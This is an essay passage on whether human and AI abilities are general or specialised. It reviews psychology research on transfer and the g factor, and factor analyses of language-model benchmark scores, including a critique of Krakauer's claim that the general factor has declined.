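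People also direct AI training. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, argues that developing AI is more like breeding domestic animals than like natural selection, because engineers can foresee some of the effects of their choices. The paper is about whether AI will become selfish, but foresight also matters for generality. Natural selection produced broad ability without anyone intending it, whereas AI companies aim for it and train their models on a huge range of subjects. If one of these models turns out to be good at many things, that may just mean the training worked as planned.

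Byrnes considers evolution a good existence proof but a poor guide to what a particular learning algorithm will do. A human brain weighing about 1.5 kilograms can learn to steer outcomes in domains that played no part in its evolution, so broad ability is physically possible and doesn't require a separate evolved mechanism for each domain. But humans have long childhoods, bodies to experiment with and other people to teach them. They are also a single case, so we can't tell which of these advantages a neural network could do without, or how varied its training would have to be.

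## Evidence that competence is specialised

The human brain can learn both rocketry and foraging, but most rocket engineers couldn't find enough food in a forest. Psychologists have found a good deal of evidence that a person's skills are separate in this way.

### Evolved modules

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argue that natural selection would not have produced a purely general learner, because such a learner would have died before it learned enough. An animal with ten possible actions at each moment has a million possible sequences of six actions, and it would starve while experimenting unless it had some built-in idea of which ones were worth trying. It would also need to know what counts as success, which differs between problems. Sweetness, for example, helps an animal choose fruit but not allies. Some facts are also too hard for one person to learn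 from experience. Children of siblings are more often unhealthy, but a parent with a few children could hardly discover this by trial and error, whereas selection acts on thousands of families. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that the mind must contain many specialised mechanisms, often called modules, each with its own built-in assumptions.

This is a good argument against a mind that starts with no assumptions, but a weaker one against a mind that starts with broad assumptions, such as that a method that has worked before will keep working. People can also learn from their elders what they couldn't discover alone.

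*The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) tested the idea on cooperation for mutual benefit. Cooperation can't last if some people take the benefits without contributing, so Cosmides expected people to be especially good at reasoning about cheats. She used the Wason selection task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and participants must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule "If there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other".

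The answer is D and 7, because the D might have the wrong number behind it and the 7 might have a D behind it. The 3 doesn't matter, because other letters can have a 3 too. Usually fewer than a quarter of people get this right.

Now suppose each card describes an employee, and the rule is "If an employee gets a pension, that employee must have worked at least ten years." The logic is the same, but 65 to 80% of people choose correctly in versions like this, where people must meet a requirement to get a benefit.

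| Version | Cards (correct choices in bold) | Usual success |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and numbers | **D**, F, 3, **7** | Under 25% |
| A benefit and its price | **Pension**, no pension, worked 12 years, **worked 8 years** | 65–80% |

Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Cosmides also used rules from invented cultures. People seem to look for cheats, whatever the rule says, rather than apply logic that the story has made easier. The University of Pennsylvania's *Leda Cosmides and the Wason Selection Task* reports that most people who take the employee's side turn over "no pension" and "worked 12 years", because to an employee, cheating means working for ten years and getting no pension. That is the wrong answer, since the rule never promised anyone a pension.

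Critics mostly accept these results but dispute the explanation. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already proposed that people learn general patterns for reasoning about permission, which would apply to pensions without any evolved mechanism for catching cheats. Other work, including *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?*, questions whether the task can test the theory. The two versions may not be equally hard, because someone who knows that a cheat takes a benefit without earning it can pick the right cards from that definition, without working out what would break an abstract rule. According to Fandom's psychology wiki, Davies and colleagues objected in 1995 that the task covers only one small part of logic, so failing it doesn't show that people lack general-purpose reasoning.

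The case for an evolved module is therefore unproven. But even on Cheng and Holyoak's account, most people can't apply reasoning to problems about letters that they apply easily to problems about pensions. This counts against the idea that a skill will spread between two problems just because they have the same structure.

### What chess masters remember

Chess seems a good place to look for general steering skill, because players have to plan, anticipate an opponent and change course. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) compared a master, an intermediate player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt, the intermediate player about eight and the beginner about four. When the researchers placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage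 almost disappeared, so he didn't simply have a better memory in general.

Chase and Simon also had the players copy a position that stayed in view. They inferred which pieces a player took in together from the player's glances at the board and pauses when working from memory. Strong players saw familiar groups, or chunks, where beginners saw separate pieces. Later researchers estimated that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. Recall gets worse even when a real position is mirrored, so a chunk seems to be a particular pattern in a particular place on the board.

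Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed later experiments and found that strong players generally kept a small advantage in recalling random boards. This needn't come from a better general memory, since a random board can contain a few familiar patterns by chance.

Recalling a position differs from choosing a move, but the two are probably connected. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters and weak players considered about the same number of moves, but masters found better ones faster. If masters steer well because they recognise a position and know what tends to work in it, most of their skill is useless outside chess. Searching through possible moves would be useful elsewhere, but it wasn't what distinguished masters from weak players in de Groot's comparison.

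Someone could still have a general talent for acquiring chunks, which recall experiments don't test. A master who took up law would have none of the patterns that lawyers know, but might learn them quickly.

### Training that doesn't spread

Teachers long defended Latin by saying that it trained the mind for other subjects. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this kind of claim on much simpler skills. In one experiment, people practised judging the areas of rectangles, learning the true area after each guess, and became much more accurate. The researchers then tested them on other shapes. All but one person had improved less on these than on shapes like those they had practised.

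Skill at judging area varied even among rectangles of similar size. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres but only 3.1 for areas of 42. With ten guesses at each size, a single jump like this could be luck, but Thorndike and Woodworth calculated that four of the six sets of results they examined had far too many jumps for luck to explain.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves performance at another only when the two share "identical elements". For example, someone who knows what 49 square centimetres looks like as a rectangle can compare a triangle with it. One participant was an exception, having noticed a tendency to guess too low and corrected for it with every shape, which is a small case of error correction carrying over.

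Yudkowsky also expects skill to spread when tasks share parts. The disagreement is about how large and how common the shared parts are. He has in mind parts like organising a long task into chunks, while Thorndike and Woodworth found shared parts as small as the memory of a rectangle.

More than a century later, researchers tried much more ambitious training. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) pooled experiments that taught children chess or music, or trained their working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. Chess instruction appeared to raise scores on tests of thinking and school subjects by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

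But many of these studies compared the trained children with children who did nothing special. Children who start an exciting new activity may try harder on the next test, or do better because they expect to. A fairer comparison uses an active control group, which does a different engaging activity. When Sala and Gobet looked only at such comparisons, the benefits nearly disappeared.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues) then combined several of these reviews with others, covering 21,968 people. It also corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successes and leave out failures. The table gives far transfer for children without learning disabilities.

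| Training | 2017 review, all studies | 2017 review, active controls | 2019 review, all studies | 2019 review, active controls and bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | 0.10 (one study) | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Across all types of training and age groups in the larger review, the average far-transfer effect fell from 0.12 to 0.00 after the corrections. Near transfer remained, with working-memory training still improving performance on other memory tests by 0.19. Sala and Gobet found in *Working memory training in typically developing children* that children's gains were proportional to how closely the test resembled the training, much as Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted.

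The figure of exactly zero is somewhat suspect, because Sala and colleagues generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero when their main test found no clear effect. This tilts the result toward the answer they expected, but their conclusion doesn't depend much on it. When they pooled all the comparisons with active control groups without correcting for publication bias, the average effect was 0.03, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.07, and even the top of that range is tiny.

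Some researchers, including 48 who wrote a paper together, think these averages hide a few kinds of training that work. Gobet and Sala respond to that paper in *Cognitive training*. They borrow an example in which 30 invented studies have the same true effect and differ only by chance. Nineteen find a significant result and eleven don't, and a reader can easily attribute the difference to, say, the workers' age or the company's size. Gobet and Sala found that chance could also explain the differences between kinds of cognitive training.

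Most of these studies measured reasoning, memory, language or schoolwork, so they are only indirect evidence about skill at steering outcomes. Learning chess, for example, might make a child slightly better at planning a school trip without improving their maths test results, although people who sell chess as mental training usually claim that it improves maths.

### Solutions people don't notice

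When training on one task doesn't help with another, people may have learned nothing useful for the second task, or may not have realised that what they learned applied. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, found a way to distinguish these explanations.

In one study, students had to work out how a doctor could use rays to save a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weak rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 8% of students thought of this unaided.

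Other students first memorised several stories, including one about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on every road would explode under a large force but not a small one, so the general sent small groups down many roads to arrive at the same time. The same approach solves the problem the students were given, but few used it unless the researchers said that one of the stories might help.

| What students had before the ray problem | Share who found the solution |
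|---|---|
| No story | 8% (4 of 50) |
| The general's story and two unrelated stories, no hint | 20% (3 of 15) |
| The general's story and two unrelated stories, with a hint | 92% (11 of 12) |
| Only the general's story, no hint | 41% (7 of 17) |

The students without the hint remembered the story as well as those with it, but 12 of the 15 said that using a story had never occurred to them. The groups were small and the researchers used only one target problem, although Bauernschmidt later confirmed in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* that the hint makes a large difference.

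In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students had to solve the general's problem themselves before they saw the medical one. Twenty-four proposed sending small groups one after another down a single road, and ten of them went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with three of the other 21 students. Spreading the rays out doesn't work, because the healthy tissue in their path receives the same rays as the tumour. So people sometimes carry over an idea that suits the first problem but not the second.

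These results partly support both sides. With a vague hint, nearly everyone could turn a military plan into a medical one without any medical training, which is hard to explain if competence is tied to its domain. Without the hint, most people didn't use the solution, even though they had learned it only a few minutes earlier. Gick and Holyoak point out that the students with the hint may have tried each of the three stories in turn. Someone facing a real problem has too many past experiences to try them all, and has to notice which ones are relevant. This is easier for a specialist, whose relevant experiences usually look like the problem.

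### Whether "general" means anything more than "human"

Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general at all, and they say two reasons people give for calling it general are circular. One is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, move around, think abstractly and do many other things. The other is that people can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues object that people define generality by what humans can do and then offer humans as the best example of it. If we defined it by what bats can do, echolocation would be a basic requirement and humans would fail.

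Moravec's paradox is cited as evidence that competence is specialised. It is the observation that chess is easy for computers and walking is hard, while the opposite is true for people. Walking feels simple to us because evolution prepared us for it, which may be one reason people's abilities seem general to them.

Goldfeder and colleagues also think that specialists will usually outperform generalists. Like Hernández-Orallo, they reason from limited resources, and they add that as a system divides these among more and more tasks, each task's share approaches zero. Training on several tasks can also make a system worse at some of them when the tasks conflict. They give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which they say should not also be the system that folds laundry.

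Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence as a goal with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, measured by speed of learning. A system would reach it if it could learn to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They expect this to take a variety of models working together, and they favour training that finds structure in unlabelled data. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

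The charge of circularity is fair when someone calls humans general without saying compared with what. But it doesn't settle whether learning to run a hospital makes a person better at running an airline. Both tasks are within the human range, and the answer doesn't depend on whether we call humans general. The point about limited resources also depends on every task needing its own share. Two tasks that share most of their parts take far fewer resources to learn together than separately, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help.

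They also concede a good deal in their proposed goal. A system that could quickly learn any human task would have a very general ability to learn, even if it used a separate specialist for each job. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably call it general and be just as worried about it.

### Whether adults have already learned the general part

The training studies may have trained people too late in life to find much effect. By the age of 20, someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has spent about 117,000 hours pursuing goals, correcting mistakes and changing plans. If general steering skill exists, people may have developed most of it by then, and a chess course would add little.

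Suppose steering skill is general and every doubling of a person's total practice raises it by one standard deviation, which would be a large effect. A 30-hour course would then raise a 20-year-old's skill by less than 0.001 standard deviations. If each hour of the course gave as much practice as a hundred hours of ordinary life, the gain would be about 0.04, well within the range that Sala and colleagues found. The same course would teach a complete beginner to play chess reasonably well. So we should expect the near-zero results if steering skill is entirely specialised, but also if it is general and people have already had plenty of practice.

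Sala and Gobet chose to study children because their abilities are still developing and should be easier to improve. But a ten-year-old has already been awake for about 50,000 hours, so a short course adds little to their experience. Years of schooling are a better test, and Sala and colleagues describe the effect of schooling on general ability as modest but fairly consistent. That fits a general skill that grows slowly, though school also teaches things that are directly useful in tests.

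The reply doesn't explain why most of Gick and Holyoak's students missed the connection between the fortress and the tumour, since they were adults who should already have had whatever general skill they were going to get. And if adults have no general skill left to gain, learning a new field won't make them better at steering in others, so the middle claim is false for them in practice, even if it was true when they were two.

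Better evidence would come from giving the same training to learners with different amounts of experience. If general skill builds up early and then levels off, far transfer should be large in beginners and shrink as they gain experience. If skill is really specialised, far transfer should be close to zero at every level of experience. Researchers can't deprive children of experience to test this, but they could use the admission cut-off dates that many schools have, which can leave two children born a few days apart with a year's difference in schooling. They could compare these children on practical problems that no school teaches.

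Studies could also measure how fast people learn. Thorndike and Woodworth noted in 1901 that practising one skill might not improve a second but still make it quicker to learn, and that their experiments would have missed this. A study could randomly assign adults to spend a year on chess, sailing or an undemanding hobby, and then teach them all to manage a simulated factory. If the chess players and sailors reached the same standard in fewer hours than the hobby group, their training would have improved something more general than chess or sailing.

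A neural network allows a cleaner test than an adult does, because it can start with random connections and no experience. If it learned to steer outcomes in one domain and then needed much less training in an unrelated one, it would have gained a general skill that adults may have had since early childhood.

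## Correlated abilities in people and animals

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this the positive manifold because the correlations between the tests are all positive. It looks like good evidence for a general ability. It is compatible with the near-zero results of chess and memory training, since those studies followed people as they practised, while the positive manifold comes from comparing different people.

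In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported how boys at a preparatory school ranked in four school subjects, in music, and in telling apart notes of nearly the same pitch. His main results came from only 22 boys.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
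| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive. French and English correlate at 0.67, so they share about 45% of their variation (0.67 squared).

### Extracting a general factor

Spearman explained the pattern by supposing that each score has two parts:

score = loading × g + a part specific to the test

Here g is the person's general ability, and a test's loading is its correlation with g. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7 and a block puzzle 0.6. Vocabulary and arithmetic then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and the puzzle at 0.48, and arithmetic and the puzzle at 0.42.

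Researchers see only the correlations and have to work backwards to the loadings. The loading for vocabulary is √(0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42) = 0.8, and the other two are calculated the same way. Squaring the loadings gives the share of each test's variation that g accounts for: 64%, 49% and 36%, or about 50% on average. With more tests, a computer finds the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations at once. In people, g typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in a set of intelligence tests, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. The statistician Cosma Shalizi puts it at around a third in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007).

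Three tests will nearly always yield an answer, so they can't show that the model is right. A fourth test provides a check. If it has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. We can then divide the four tests into two pairs in three different ways and multiply the correlations of the two pairs. The result should be the same each time:

0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

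Spearman's four school subjects give 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are fairly close. But larger and more varied sets of tests failed checks of this kind, so psychologists added narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability. They often placed g above these factors to explain why they also correlate.

The factor doesn't depend much on which tests researchers choose. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which looks for a similar factor in AI benchmark scores, cites evidence that the factors from separately constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. However, a factor can be a useful summary of correlations without causing them. Shalizi points out that some general factor must mathematically appear whenever all the correlations are positive, and he found one in data on cars, where it mostly measured size.

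### Thomson's dice

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many separate abilities can produce the same pattern. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, started with dice. If someone throws a handful of dice, leaves half of them on the table and throws the rest again, the two totals correlate at 0.5, because half the dice are the same. In his model, each die stands for a mental process and each total for a test score. If one test uses *a* processes, another uses *b*, and they have *c* in common, their correlation is

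r = c / √(a × b)

Suppose the mind has 1,000 independent processes of equal importance, and each test draws on a random 500. Any two tests share about 250 processes, so they correlate at about 250 ÷ 500 = 0.5. Factor analysis of ten such tests gives a single factor with a loading of about 0.71 on every test, which accounts for half the variation, as in people. Yet only about one of the 1,000 processes is used in all ten tests.

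Thomson also designed ten tests, with no process appearing in more than five of them. He and his students threw 5,220 dice to simulate a class of 36 boys, and the scores met Spearman's criterion for a general factor. Shalizi ran a similar simulation on a computer with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. In his first run, one factor accounted for 48% of the variation, though the average over a thousand runs was 29%.

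Thomson concluded only that the correlations can't establish whether general ability is real. Nearly a century later, *Measuring mental capacity* reached much the same conclusion, finding that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different things about the brain.

Other evidence might distinguish them. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three objections to Thomson's model raised by the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they should use few processes. Some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes harms one specific ability, whereas the model predicts it would harm many. These are problems for a model in which tests draw on processes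 at random, but perhaps less so for one in which some processes matter more than others.

Thomson's model is close to the weak claim, that steering in different domains shares some parts. It would also support the middle claim if practice improved every process a task uses. In the example with 1,000 processes, practising one test would improve the 500 it uses. Those would include half of the processes used by any other test, so the other test's score would rise by half as much. The training studies found nothing like this. If Thomson was right about why tests correlate, practice must mainly improve something narrower than the processes the tests share.

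### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues propose that mental abilities are correlated because they help each other develop, an explanation they call mutualism. Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies let the child use memory more efficiently. A general factor of intelligence could therefore arise without a single cause. The idea came from biologists' equations for systems such as lakes. A lake with clear water may also have more fish and a greater variety of plants, because each part of a healthy lake can help the others. An ecologist who measured many lakes might find a general factor of lake quality even if it had no single cause.

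In their model, each ability grows at the rate

a × x × (1 − x/K) + a × x × S/K

- x is the present level of the ability.
- a determines how fast it grows.
- K is the limit it would reach on its own.
- S is the help it gets from the other abilities, found by multiplying the level of each by the strength of its link to this one and adding up the results.

An ability stops growing when its level x equals K + S, where K is its own limit and S is the support it gets from the person's other abilities. The simulation included 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. It set the strength of every link between abilities to 0.05 and drew each person's limits independently, with an average of 3. A typical ability ends up at 12, since 12 = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12. The final abilities correlated at about 0.5 and fitted a single general factor, even though the limits were unrelated and the model contained no general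 ability.

Unlike Thomson's model, the mutualism model includes transfer. Solving the equations for all 16 abilities shows that raising one limit by 1 point raises that ability by about 1.14 points and each of the others by about 0.19, or a sixth as much. This would be a small version of the middle claim, though the fraction depends on the strength of the links, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. The final levels depend only on the limits and the links, so a course that improved an ability without raising its limit would have no lasting effect, which makes mutualism compatible with the disappointing training results.

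Some evidence from young people supports mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed people aged 14 to 25, testing 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies made greater gains in reasoning, and those who reasoned better made greater gains in vocabulary. Mutualism explained the changes better than a general ability did. But nobody assigned the participants to learn more words, so something else, such as a good school, might have improved both abilities.

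### A shared bottleneck

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a third explanation, process overlap theory, in 2016. Like Thomson, they think test scores correlate because the tests require some of the same mental processes. But they distinguish specialised processes, such as those for words or shapes, from executive ones, which control attention in many kinds of task. Conway and colleagues write that no process is involved in every test item, so g is a result of the overlap and not an ability that causes the correlations.

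The theory also treats executive processes as a bottleneck. Someone weak in one spatial process may be able to compensate with another, but not with a large vocabulary or good attention. Suppose someone gets the spatial part of a puzzle right 90% of the time and the executive part right 50% of the time. They solve the puzzle 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 50%, but raising the executive part to 90% would give 81%.

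This explanation is the most relevant of the three to steering, because the executive processes that Kovacs and Conway suggest include keeping a goal in mind. If they are right, someone with better executive processes should steer better in many fields, and practising chess would help a person run a business only if it improved those processes, not just their knowledge of chess. However, Conway and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't yet specify what the executive processes are or how they are related.

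### Planning and problem-solving

Most intelligence tests consist of short problems with known answers, so they show little about whether someone can steer a project through months of setbacks. Spearman tried to measure children's "common sense" outside school, and estimated its correlation with general intelligence at 0.98. That figure relied on other people's impressions of the children and on a correction for measurement error. The same correction produced correlations of 1.01 and 1.04, which are impossible, so 0.98 is probably too high.

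Duncan's experiments on following new rules are better evidence about one part of steering. Performance in them shared about 32% of its variation with fluid intelligence, which van der Maas and colleagues note is highly correlated with g. A test of following new rules would therefore probably load substantially on g. But Duncan gave people the rules, so they didn't have to choose their own subgoals, decide what to find out or recover from a failed plan. Someone could be good at following instructions without being good at any of these.

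### Animals

If animals have a general factor, it can't come from learning to do well on tests at school. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the evidence and found that recent studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence. They warn that a statistical factor isn't enough to establish general intelligence, particularly in primates, and propose further tests. A mouse that is healthier or less afraid of people might do better in every maze without being more intelligent.

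A factor within a species is also different from a factor between species. Some chimpanzees might do better than others on every task, even if chimpanzees as a species are good at only a few kinds of task. Conversely, one species might outdo another at everything even if abilities were uncorrelated among its own members. The argument that selection for foraging produced a general ability depends mainly on differences between species. The evidence on those differences is mixed, since the toddlers in Herrmann and colleagues' study far outdid chimpanzees on social tasks but only matched them on physical ones.

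Burkart and colleagues treat general intelligence and specialised modules as compatible. In their account, some modules develop automatically and have fixed content, while others form when an animal learns a skill so well that it becomes automatic. A chess master's memory for familiar positions would be a module of the second kind. If so, specialised skills in adults are weak evidence against a general ability to learn, because that ability may have produced them. Burkart and colleagues also find support for the idea that young animals need social contact to develop survival skills, which fits the evidence that much of human ability depends on culture.

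### Ranking pigeons

Yudkowsky accepts that the human g factor is some evidence for general intelligence, but he considers the difference between humans and chimpanzees much stronger evidence. He thinks differences between people are the wrong place to look, and compares studying them to trying to build the first flying machine by ranking pigeons on speed and turning radius, then extracting a general factor of flying ability. He says it would be much more useful to ask how birds stay in the air at all.

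The analogy seems right, because correlations between individuals can't reveal what all of them share. Every healthy pigeon has wings, so wings explain none of the differences between healthy pigeons. Similarly, if all people had excellent general machinery for planning and differed only in unrelated specialised skills, there would be no positive manifold. Conversely, if some pigeons had parasites that made them worse at every kind of flying, the general factor might mostly measure parasites.

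### From test scores to steering

The positive manifold supports the weak claim well. Spearman's and Thomson's explanations and process overlap theory all involve something shared across tasks, and even mutualism requires abilities to be useful to one another. Poor health or schooling could produce some of the correlations without any shared parts, but probably not the close link between g and following new rules.

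It supports the middle claim poorly. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* observes that believers in a general ability interpret a statistic about differences between people as an ability inside each person that helps with many tasks. Even if they are right, the ability may not improve with practice. Tall people have an advantage in both basketball and the high jump, but practising basketball doesn't make anyone taller. If g is more like height than like fitness, people who are good at steering outcomes in one field will tend to be good at it in others, but training them in one field will do little for the rest.

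The positive correlations between abilities do not support the strong claim. If two abilities correlate at 0.5 and both follow a bell curve, only about a third of the people in the top tenth for one are also in the top tenth for the other. People in the top tenth for the first ability average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in it, but only 0.9 above the mean in the second. Spearman himself noted that the best musician at the preparatory school was far from the top intellectually.

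He also thought that universities were a poor place to look for natural correlations between abilities, because students choose a few subjects and neglect the others. In data from Columbia University, the correlations between subjects were somewhat smaller than among his schoolboys. Adults who have spent decades in one profession have specialised much further than students, so the correlations between their skills may be smaller still.

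## Correlated scores in language models

Language models also have a positive manifold, and it is stronger than in people. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slightly altered copies of others, and removing the near-duplicates left 591. The 12 tests covered subjects such as mathematics, law, health, history and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation.

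Some of the difference from people may come from the tests. Half had 300 questions or more, so luck had little effect on their scores. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the tests measured spatial ability, so they may also have been more alike than the tests in a good intelligence battery. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower factors under the general one, including fluid reasoning and reading. That model failed, and they found only one narrower factor, which combined reading and factual knowledge.

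Newer models give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares how different benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. So a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on benchmarks in other categories almost as well as on others in the same category.

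These correlations are the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its value on the index.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.

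The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a = 0.1, those models should score 27% and 73%. Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. One number per model predicts most of the scores well. This is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't explain why the scores are correlated.

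### Everything improves at once

A new model usually has more computing power, better data and newer training methods behind it than an old one. Its developers have probably also worked on coding, mathematics and medicine at the same time. All of its scores would then be higher even if none of these skills helped with the others.

Suppose a model's score on each of four benchmarks is the sum of the developer's overall budget, which affects all four equally, and luck, which is independent for each benchmark. If the standard deviation is 2 for budgets and 1 for luck, any two benchmarks correlate at 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. A general factor then accounts for 85% of the variation, even though this example includes no transfer between benchmarks.

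Epoch AI warns that release dates and training compute inflate its own correlations. Some benchmarks have scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and the 2025 models will score higher on almost any two tests. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor also correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in its network. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text. A larger network may learn more chemistry and more law from that text without the chemistry helping it with the law.

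Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 reasoning tasks and found that controlling for model size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. A statistical model that included size and allowed for S-shaped scores instead gave two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%. But allowing for S-shaped scores alone gave nearly the same split, so the number of "abilities" depends partly on how the analyst scales the scores.

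Krakauer removed the time trend instead. Nineteen models had scores on all five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). He summarised the scores with principal components, which are weighted sums chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation. Krakauer then estimated how fast each benchmark's scores rose with release date and kept only how far each model scored above or below the trend. The first component still accounted for 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were still positive.

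*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that, in a larger and more recent sample, the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after a similar adjustment. But the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

So release date explains some of the general factor but probably not all of it. Differences in budget could explain the rest, since two companies that release models in the same month may spend very different amounts. But if developers are improving one general ability every year, adjusting for release date removes much of the evidence for that ability.

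### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as developers began to build more specialised models. He divided the models into periods and analysed four of the benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
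| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last figure is very weak evidence of a fall. To see how large a component could arise by chance, Krakauer repeatedly shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models, a method called parallel analysis. With seven models, the first component reached 64% or more in about one shuffle in twenty. Chance produces even larger components with four models, and Krakauer acknowledges he couldn't run the test on so few.

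The fall from 92% to 80% is based on a few more models, but it needn't mean that models had become more specialised. Krakauer says that a time trend can't explain the fall because the models within each period came out only months apart. However, the 92% period lasted about a year and the 80% period only about six months. Models released closer together differ less in overall strength, so separate luck on each benchmark matters more. In the imaginary world with four benchmarks, halving the spread of budgets lowers the correlations from 0.8 to 0.5 and the general factor's share from 85% to 63%, even though the models are no more specialised. Benchmarks that most models have nearly mastered cause the same problem, because models' scores on them differ little.

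Krakauer also looked for specialisation by subtracting the general factor (the first component) from each model's five scores and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concludes that the general factor hides trade-offs, for example between knowledge and coding.

But the average correlation has to be about −0.25 as a matter of arithmetic. The first component gives all five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so subtracting it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Suppose a model's scores, measured in standard deviations from the mean of each benchmark, are 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Its average is 1.0, and subtracting that leaves 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. These remainders always add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on another.

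Let there be K benchmarks, let v be the variance of each remainder, and let c be the average covariance between two of them. Since the remainders add up to zero for every model, the variance of their sum is also zero:

K × v + K × (K − 1) × c = 0

The average correlation is c ÷ v, which equals −1 ÷ (K − 1), or −0.25 for five benchmarks. Krakauer would have found roughly the same average if the differences left after removing the general factor had been due only to chance.

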